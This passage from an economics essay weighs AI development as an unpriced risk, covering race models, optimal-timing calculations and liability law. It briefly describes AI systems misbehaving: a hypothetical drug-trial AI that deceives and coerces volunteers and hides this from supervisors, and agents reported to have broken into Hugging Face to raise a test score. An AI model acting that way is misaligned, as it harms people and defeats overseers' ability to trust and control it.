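The disagreement also depends on how much the winner takes. In all of these models, companies would have little reason to hurry if second place were worth nearly as much as first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that latecomers often do well, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. AI development may also have no finishing line, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead rather than to win a single prize. So far no company has taken the whole market, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell leading models. This is weak evidence against Tan, though, because his argument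 is about AI far more powerful than anything on sale today.

A large shared loss is one of five conditions that Askell and colleagues say help companies cooperate. The other four are trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others cheat, and little to gain from cheating. Tan's example doesn't meet the last two, because a company that breaks an agreement to wait wins the prize and the rival that waits loses it.

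*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI development with nuclear weapons. Suppose building the weapons costs 1 unit, and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. Both countries then build them, and each ends up 1 unit worse off than if neither had. Using the weapons is a different game, because a country that expects retaliation doesn't want to strike first. AI development resembles building the weapons if the danger comes only from how people later use the finished system, but it is closer to using them if development itself could cause the disaster.

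*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is not in the racers' own interest, because people who favour it overestimate what the winner would gain and underestimate the risks, and because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The last point is a good reply to the claim that a rival will go ahead anyway, since the rival may be going ahead partly in response. It is less persuasive when the rival has other reasons to hurry, such as investors to satisfy.

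### When companies can see each other stop

In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study companies that can change course during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two companies that can develop AI at any rate from a complete pause to full speed. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap.

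Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if they raced and by 2 percent if they moved only as fast as safety research. If racing also carried a risk of disaster above 2 percent a year, that risk would outweigh the 2 percentage points of extra growth, and both companies would be better off if both held back. In the full model, companies always race when the danger is low, can settle into either racing or restraint when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high. They are more likely to hold back if they are patient or if safety research moves faster.

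This is the most hopeful of the models, because companies that care only about their own profits can restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. But they do so only when the danger to their profits is large enough. With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the two companies in the example would earn more by racing. If the disaster were human extinction, a 1 percent risk would mean about 82 million expected deaths in the first year. Even when competition doesn't push companies into risks that are bad for themselves, the original externality remains, because their profits don't reflect the harm to everyone else.

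Restraint is also harder to maintain when companies hide what they have built. The longer a company keeps a new model secret, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a company that stops knows its rival will then want to stop too. Both may carry on until disaster strikes if the news travels slowly enough, or if each thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops.

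This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and choose a safety level once, so they can't respond to what the others choose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival has stopped and can still respond. Knowing that a competitor is close behind encourages a company to hurry, while knowing that the competitor has stopped makes it safer for the company to stop too. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster news is not always better, since it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

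### What developers say and do

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Amodei publicly called for pacing AI development in September, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

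These answers suggest a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would keep going even if it knew that all its rivals had stopped. But companies risk nothing by promising to stop on a condition that nobody expects to be met. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that companies may support regulation because common rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics of pacing suspect that the motive is instead to protect today's leading companies and their profits.

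Companies' behavior is also hard to interpret. Tan sees evidence for his model in the United States and China speeding up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. He also mentions that OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned. But companies would also race if they thought the danger was small or simply wanted the money.

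The clearest test so far is Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published rules for handling dangerous models, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition closely matches the models. A company well ahead of its rivals can make people safer by pausing, because that delays the most dangerous systems. A company level with its rivals would delay them much less and might lose its place. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative strategy, the leader also pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research, while a company that has fallen behind keeps racing. Unlike Anthropic's new rule, their strategy requires tied companies to pause together when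 they are only slightly ahead of safety research.

The change might also have reduced Anthropic's influence over its rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to going slower can lead its competitors to slow down too. Anthropic's pledge was probably never very convincing, because the company could drop it at any time, but dropping it makes its next pledge harder to believe.

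One could defend Anthropic's decision by arguing that pausing alone would have achieved little, but every other developer could make the same argument. If they all adopted Anthropic's rule and the race stayed close, none of them would ever have to pause.

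## Do the benefits to others outweigh the risks?

AI can have unpriced benefits as well as unpriced risks. If slowing AI down delayed a cure for cancer by a year, most of the people who died waiting would be strangers to the developers. The argument's fifth premise, that the benefits do not offset the risks, is probably the hardest to defend.

### The case that there is too little AI

Inventors rarely collect much of what their inventions are worth, because rivals copy them and competition pushes prices down. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 percent of the value they created. If the same is true of AI, a developer that earns $10 billion from a model creates another $490 billion for everyone else. But the developer wouldn't build the model if it cost $11 billion, even though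 it would be worth $500 billion to the world. On this view, companies build too little AI, and governments should subsidise it instead of restraining it.

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent even 1 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 620,000 preventable deaths.

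These benefits can justify only a limited amount of risk. The imaginary $10 billion project discussed earlier had an expected harm of $82 trillion, far more than the extra $490 billion in benefits to outsiders. Counting those benefits raises the largest acceptable risk of extinction from about 1 in 8 million to about 1 in 160,000.

Nordhaus's figure is also an average over past innovations, and frontier AI may be different because companies are racing. If a rival would have released an equally good model a month later, the first company gives the world only one extra month of use, but it might take most of the market. It could then earn more than it contributes, which would give it too much reason to hurry.

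### How long should a planner run the machine?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who cares about everyone and decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everybody in any given year.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. If *u*(*c*) is the well-being a person gets from consuming *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being from one more dollar, then the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

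*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

If AI raises consumption by *g* percent a year and carries a δ percent chance of extinction a year, the planner should stop when *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, equals *g*/δ. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. At that point, another year of AI would add 10 percent to consumption, but a 1 percent chance of losing something worth ten times annual consumption would exactly cancel the gain.

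Suppose *v*, the value of a year of life, is six years of consumption today. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them, so *v* rises towards ten. How quickly it rises depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls.

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Best time to run the AI | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
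| A quarter as much | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

In the top row, greater wealth can make people better off without limit, and the planner accepts a 1 in 3 chance of killing everyone. In the other rows, a moderately rich person already has most of the benefit money can bring, so the planner stops within five years. In the middle row, even infinite wealth would make people only a sixth better off than they are now, so no amount of money would justify a total risk above 1 in 7.

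The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2 percent instead of 1, the planner would stop using the AI once a year of life was worth five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so the planner would never switch the AI on, whichever row of the table is right.

Longer lives can justify more risk than higher incomes can, because people don't tire of extra years as they do of extra money. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80 without making anyone richer, a person who cared only about how many years they could expect to live would accept any risk of immediate death below 50 percent. Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality, a result he later called surprising in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The case for taking large risks with AI therefore rests mostly on medicine,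 and much less on economic growth.

### Bostrom's surgery

In his paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or cure ageing.

People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it now would therefore raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

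The 97 percent figure is based on average life expectancy, which can rise even if most people are killed. If an AI killed 97 percent of people and the other 3 percent lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would call this an improvement. Bostrom uses the calculation only as a starting point, and his later models allow for people who value their first decades more than later centuries.

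A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's formula for the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once.

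Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But in Bostrom's model 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four fifths of them, about 2 percent of all people, would have survived an immediate launch. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. The table starts from this case and changes the assumptions. The rows about current deaths and the 20 extra years apply Bostrom's formula to new inputs.

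| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Risk of 20%, falling by a tenth each year | 8 months |
| Risk of 10% instead | None |
| Risk of 50% instead | 9.4 years |
| Risk falls by only a hundredth each year | None |
| People discount future years of life by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| The same discount, but life after the launch is twice as good | None |
| The same again, but extra years matter less the more a person has | 1.1 years |
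| Success adds 20 years to life instead of 1,360 | 11 years |
| People die at today's actual rate | 11 years |

Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Progress against ageing without superintelligence would also justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Hurrying would be better if nearly finished systems made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons.

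The last row of the table deserves more attention than Bostrom gives it. He gets his death rate of 2.5 percent a year by dividing one by 40 years, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of humanity a year. His model spreads the risk of death evenly over people's lives, when in fact most people are unlikely to die soon and the risk rises with age, so it overstates the deaths during a short wait about threefold. With the actual rate, the best wait in the basic case is about 11 years, or somewhat less because the people now alive are getting older. This correction removes much of the case for hurrying, and it doesn't depend on any ethical view.

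Bostrom advises moving quickly towards very capable AI and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is understandable, since readers are more likely to remember the surgery analogy than the qualifications, but several rows of the table support waiting a decade.

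### People who do not exist yet

The main complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that Bostrom leaves out future generations. One critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that we might not be here if they had.

Philosophers disagree about whether this objection is fair. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills but doesn't harm people who are never born. On the total view, which adds up all the well-being there will ever be, extinction also destroys the value of every life that would have followed.

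On the total view, delay seems to sacrifice very little. If humanity could otherwise flourish for another million years, a ten-year delay loses 1/100,000 of its future, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. But it has to lower the total risk of extinction, and if superintelligence would protect people from pandemics and nuclear war, waiting for it would leave them exposed to those dangers for longer.

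Even a little concern for future people changes Bostrom's results. One participant in the discussion calculated what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the basic case, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years, remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

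It is hard to tell whether people have that much concern. Bostrom replied to his critics that governments act more as though they want to benefit their present citizens than everyone who might ever live, and that they often leave future generations in debt. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But governments do plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries. Bostrom said he considered the person-affecting view only one part of a more plausible position.

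Economists often avoid the question by discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh shows that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the life of Christopher Columbus would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. Discounting makes sense for money because people can invest it and have more later, but they can't do the same with lives.

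Even if we leave out future people, we can't assume that developers will take the right amount of risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who want to live longer should accept even more. Better safety techniques might therefore not reduce the total risk, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

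### When growth makes people safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can sometimes reduce total risk. They suggest that people may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. As people grow richer, they become more willing to pay for safety, so faster growth might end that period sooner.

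If the dangerous period lasted 50 years, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be about 39 percent. If faster growth shortened the period to 25 years, the total risk would fall to about 22 percent. But if faster growth also doubled the yearly risk to 2 percent, the total would be back to about 40 percent, and any larger increase would make people less safe than they would be with slower growth.

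The argument therefore works best for dangers that exist whether or not anyone hurries. An engineered pandemic is one example, because each year brings another chance of one until defences improve. The argument works less well for the danger of launching a system that nobody knows how to control, because the launch itself creates that danger and launching sooner doesn't reduce it. Faster economic growth is also different from faster growth in AI capability, because a richer society can spend its money on safer laboratories or better safety research.

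Leigh's lecture also describes a less hopeful result from Growiec and Prettner. In some versions of their model, a typical person would prefer not to develop transformative AI, even though it might make everyone extraordinarily rich. He compares the technology to a bridge that halves people's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing under all of them.

### Extreme tails

The calculations so far treat the risk as a known number. In what he called the dismal theorem, the economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that when people are very unsure how bad things could get, the worst outcomes can dominate the calculation.

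Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, a 2 percent chance of causing $10 trillion, and a 0.4 percent chance of causing $100 trillion. The expected harm from these outcomes is $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion. Each outcome is five times less likely than the one before but ten times worse, so it adds twice as much to the total. Statisticians call this a fat tail. The total depends mainly on how bad the worst possible outcome is, which is what people know least about.

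The loss AI could cause has a maximum. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost the people alive today $82,000 trillion, which is enormous but finite. Someone who counts trillions of future people would put the maximum much higher, so people who disagree about whether to count them will also disagree about how large the worst losses could be.

Weitzman's argument is a good reason not to decide the matter on a best guess. But it doesn't automatically favour caution, because the benefits of AI may have a fat tail too. A small chance of living for 1,400 years dominates Bostrom's calculation, just as a small chance of extinction dominates Weitzman's. If tails dominate on both sides, multiplying probabilities by payoffs gives an answer that depends almost entirely on guesses. It may then be more useful to look for ways to keep most of the benefit while preventing the worst outcomes.

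### How much safety is worth buying

Jones asks a narrower question in his 2025 paper. He assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and works out how much people should spend to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at $10 million. At that figure, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. Jones notes that during Covid-19 the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

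Jones also has to assume how well spending reduces the risk. In his main case, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Jones also tried ten million random combinations of assumptions, and spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in 65 percent of them. In another 33 percent, the best amount was nothing, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. These results don't include benefits to future generations.

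The main case doesn't fit the $100,000 figure, however. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, and in the model it lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The paper, an early draft, seems to mix its units, because it measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a decade's income. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing.

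This weakens Jones's headline result but not the case for spending on safety, which depends on how large the risk is and how well money reduces it. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 a person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of death by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. If the risk in the main case were 5 percent instead of 1, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. Counting future people would also be enough to change the answer. One of Jones's variants gives weight to a future population as large as today's, which triples the value at stake, so the first dollar would buy about $1.25 worth of safety.

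### A good project can still be too dangerous

Even if AI does far more good than harm, developers may not be careful enough. Suppose a company is about to release a medical AI that will bring outsiders $100 billion of benefits and $30 billion of expected harm. The company could cut the expected harm to $10 billion by spending $2 billion on testing.

| | Benefit to outsiders | Expected harm to outsiders | Cost of testing | Net gain to everyone |
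|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | $100 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $70 billion |
| Release after testing | $100 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $88 billion |

The world is better off with the untested system than with no system. But it would gain another $18 billion from the tests, and a company that doesn't pay for the harm has no reason to run them. A subsidy for the benefits wouldn't give it a reason, because the company would collect the subsidy whether or not it ran the tests. To make the right decisions about both building and testing the system, the company would need to be rewarded for the benefits and charged for the harm.

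The unpriced benefits and risks would cancel out only if nobody could reduce one without reducing the other in proportion. That doesn't seem true of AI, since better security for a test environment makes outsiders safer without depriving them of any medicine. Delay is a harder case because it postpones the benefits, and the calculations by Jones and Bostrom are directly relevant to it.

The fifth premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs. To show that developers take too little care, it is enough to find a precaution that would cost less than the harm it prevented, counting any delayed benefits as part of the cost. The total risk has to exceed the total benefit only if the claim is that the world would be better off without AI, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it does. Jones reaches a similar view at the end of his paper, saying that AI laboratories clearly create "huge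 externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

### Who agreed to the operation?

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's comparison leaves the decision to a planner who ignores what the patient wants. A surgeon who thinks an operation would double a patient's life expectancy still has to ask the patient. Many people care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as whether their children will have a future, and others don't want to live for 1,400 years.

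Bostrom replied that one can study how a choice would affect people without saying who should make it. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help developers, who are making the choice. Expected benefits alone don't justify that choice, because people exposed to AI can't refuse the risk or the benefits, whereas a worker can turn down a dangerous job that pays more.

These people would also disagree about when to launch. In Bostrom's model with safety improving by a tenth each year, a person with five years left to live should want to launch at once if the risk is below about 65 percent, while a person with 60 years left should want to do so only if it is below about 13 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, the older person would see a pause as fatal and the younger one would see an immediate launch as reckless, and both would be right about their own interests. Bostrom thinks giving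 extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since any one person could then stop AI for everybody. The same rule would have stopped cars and aircraft, which put bystanders at risk without their consent. Patients who might die during a pause in AI development haven't consented to that either. Societies usually handle such conflicts by letting elected governments limit the risks people may impose on one another, and by making those who exceed the limits pay. This gives people a say without giving each of them a veto. It is far from perfect, especially for people in other countries and people not yet born, but it is a better substitute for consent than the judgment of a company that profits from going ahead.

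## Can lawsuits and insurance make developers pay for the risk?

Under tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, a court can make a person who injures someone else pay for the harm. If the soap factory's neighbours could collect $25,000 after every explosion, the owner would expect to pay $25 in damages for each ton he made and would stop at two tons. The government wouldn't need to know how likely an explosion was or which valve would prevent it. The owner, who knows the tank best, would have to work that out himself.

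In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes governing AI mainly through lawsuits. He contrasts AI with climate change, where a carbon tax works better than lawsuits because nobody can trace a particular flood to one power station. Harm from an AI system is usually easier to trace to the company that built or ran it. This was true of the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had to do the tracing.

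### Negligence and strict liability

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay for the harm no matter how careful it was.

Suppose the factory owner has already fitted the best valve on the market, and each ton still carries the same risk of an explosion. Under negligence, he has taken all the care a court could reasonably require, so he owes the neighbours nothing and makes four tons, whereas under strict liability he makes two. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence can make people careful about how they do something dangerous but does little to limit how much of it they do. A court might examine how a developer tested a model, for example, but it would be unlikely to ask whether the developer should have waited another year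 before building it.

Weil adds a reason specific to AI, which is that no established safety practice makes a very capable system safe. Reasonable care usually means following established practice, so a developer that did what its competitors do would have a good defence, and inventing something better wouldn't help it in court. Under strict liability, preventing an accident saves the developer money even if nobody else in the industry knows how to prevent it. Judges and juries also don't have to decide what a careful AI developer would have done.

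American courts already apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he would treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way. If one company trained a model, a second adapted it and a third sold it, a victim might be able to sue all three. In most states, the victim could collect the full damages from any company the court found liable, and the companies would then divide the amount among themselves.

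Victims can also try to sue under product liability law. *Artificial intelligence on trial*, by Loughran and Jones, describes a Florida case in which a mother blamed an AI chatbot for her son's suicide. The court let her claims proceed, rejecting the company's argument that the chatbot was a service and not a product. But product liability is less strict than it sounds, because influential guidance for American judges has treated faulty designs under a test closer to negligence since 1998, according to Hyperdimensional's blog post *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

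The same post warns that lawsuits could stifle innovation, noting that the United States limited liability for Covid-19 vaccines, SpaceX launches, phone towers and internet companies, all of which did well. This is a reasonable worry, but lawmakers may have protected these technologies because they already looked valuable. Weil's answer is to pay developers for the benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes while still charging them for the harm. The earlier medical AI example showed that a developer needs both incentives to make the right decisions.

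Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave customers worse off even if it prevents accidents. Many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. If developers also have to insure against the same injuries, they will pass the cost on through higher prices. Suppose strict liability prevented $2 worth of accidents per customer each year but added $8 per customer to the total cost of insurance, partly because liability claims need lawyers. Each customer would then be $6 a year worse off overall.

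This is a good argument against applying strict liability to every minor injury. It is weaker when the victims aren't customers, because the higher prices then fall on people who benefit from the product. It also has little bearing on a catastrophe, since people don't have insurance that would cover one.

### A defendant that cannot pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses the main weakness of liability. A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Like the shareholders protected by limited liability, it can ignore any harm beyond what it could lose. It also has little reason to buy insurance. If a developer with $10 billion had a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, a policy covering all of it would cost at least $1 billion. Without insurance, the developer could lose no more than its $10 billion, so its average loss would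 be only $100 million.

A law could require developers to buy insurance, but insurers also have limits on what they can pay. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies tend to cover around $10 billion. If a court valued each life at $10 million, that would cover about 1,000 deaths. A much larger disaster might stop the courts from working, and no one could sue after human extinction.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion does something that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $100 million. Even if courts still functioned afterward, they could take no more than $1 trillion from the company, so under ordinary liability it would expect to lose only $1 million, or 1 percent of the expected harm.

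### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident happens. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. They can sometimes add punitive damages, usually because the defendant behaved very badly. Weil wants them to do so whenever an accident shows that the developer was also risking a catastrophe too large to compensate.

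In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that deploying such a system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

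But $2 billion is the right amount only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If it had a one in ten chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million. In the interview with AXRP, Weil talks about spreading the expected harm over the cases where victims can collect. The award that does this is

award = (chance of catastrophe × size of the loss) / chance of a compensable accident.

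Suppose the conduct of the company risking $100 trillion also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that the company could pay for. To make the company's expected payment equal the $100 million of expected harm, the award for the smaller accident has to be $100 million divided by 0.01, or $10 billion. The table shows how the award changes as the smaller accident becomes less likely.

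| Chance of a compensable accident | Punitive award needed | Could a company worth $1 trillion pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | Yes, but beyond the usual limit of insurance |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | Only with everything it has |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | No |

The remedy therefore works only if near misses are much more likely than catastrophes. Because the company is worth a hundredth of the possible loss, they have to be at least 100 times as likely. For human extinction, valuing each life at $10 million, they would have to be at least 82,000 times as likely. If a developer had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the remedy would work only if it also had at least an 8 percent chance of causing a compensable accident first.

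Weil accepts that his plan would fail if such warnings were rare, but he sees no strong reason to expect them to be. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations without doing enormous damage, which supports his view. It is less clear how many of these break-ins were near misses. A court would have to decide whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score could easily have caused a catastrophe, and the people who studied the attack disagree about what it means.

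The prospect of a large award might at least persuade more victims to sue. Hugging Face, for example, decided against a long legal fight with OpenAI, but a $10 billion award would have been a strong reason to reconsider. Large awards would also give developers more reason to hide accidents. If half of all accidents stayed hidden, the award would have to double to $20 billion to deter developers as much.

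### Is such an award lawful, and could a jury calculate it?

American courts generally allow punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The constitutional guarantee of due process also limits how large the punitive award can be relative to the victim's loss. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and in Weil's drug trial they are 200 times the compensation.

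Suppose the company's smaller accident did $20 million of damage and the court allowed nine times that in punitive damages. The award would be $180 million instead of $10 billion. With a 1 percent chance of paying it, the company's expected loss would be $1.8 million, so more than 98 percent of the risk would still be unpriced.

Weil notes that some precedents allow higher multiples, and that a legislature could remove the need to prove malice. Charging a company for a disaster that didn't happen is like fining speeding drivers who have hit nobody, which most people think is fair because the drivers put others in danger. But drivers know the speed limit in advance, whereas a developer couldn't know what probability a jury would choose.

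That probability would come from expert witnesses who disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. Weil told AXRP that juries could make large errors as long as they weren't biased in one direction. This is true if the errors average out, but they might not. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries overestimate the risk tenfold and the other half underestimate it tenfold. They would award $100 billion and $1 billion, for an average of about $50 billion, five times too much. Errors that look balanced would therefore make developers far too cautious, at least until the awards exceeded what they could pay.

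Weil also replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. A regulator has to make that estimate before the system is in use, while a jury can study how the system failed. The jury's extra evidence is a real advantage, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable, because one accident reveals little about the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

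In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula that would spare juries from estimating the risk. It multiplies the damages by a fixed factor for each warning sign, from a list of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI system deceiving its owners, improving itself or stealing other people's property. With a factor of three, three signs would make the damages 27 times as high. A developer could see in advance which behaviour would cost it most. But someone would have to choose the factor, and the number chosen might have little to do with the real size of the risk.

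### Preventing the wrong accidents

A developer facing a $10 billion award would want to avoid the small accident that triggers it, but the measures that prevent that accident may not prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the company can buy one or both of two safety measures. A $20 million filter makes the small accident ten times less likely but doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. A $30 million improvement in alignment halves the chance of each. The table leaves out the damage from the small accident, and the award stays at $10 billion whatever the company does.

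| The company buys | Cost of safety | Expected award | Total cost to the company | Expected harm from catastrophe | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| The filter | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million | $120 million |
| Better alignment | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million | $50 million | $80 million |
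| Both | $50 million | $5 million | $55 million | $50 million | $100 million |

The company buys only the filter, which is the worst choice for everyone else. The filter makes the public less safe in one respect, because it prevents small accidents that would have served as warnings.

The court could solve this by raising the award when accidents become rarer. If the company had installed the filter, the award would rise to $100 billion, so the company would do best by improving alignment instead. But the court would have to know how likely the accident had been. Weil proposes attaching the largest punitive damages to accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe, so that preventing one also helps to prevent the other. That is sensible, but the jury would need to know how each safety measure affects both risks.

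Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages would give developers a clear enough signal about what to fix. Developers might decide that spending on good lawyers is less risky than spending on safety research.

Lawsuits may do little about the risk that one developer creates by making its rivals hurry. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court could plausibly hold it liable. In Tan's model of a race, the penalty has to be twice each company's loss, which suggests that even the developer that caused the accident might need to pay more than the usual damages. Developers could also move to countries that don't enforce American judgments.

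### Charging before anything happens

Insurance could make developers pay now for damages they might owe later. Weil wants a law that requires developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could deploy a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough money to cover it alone. This would help with the over-optimistic developer discussed earlier, because the insurer would charge him no matter how safe he thought his system was.

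Private insurers can't cover a catastrophe, so Trout wants the government to act as the insurer of last resort. Developers would have to pay it a fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on the expected harm, so the company in the example would pay $100 million before it started training. It would owe this however rare smaller accidents were, because the charge wouldn't depend on a court seeing a near miss first.

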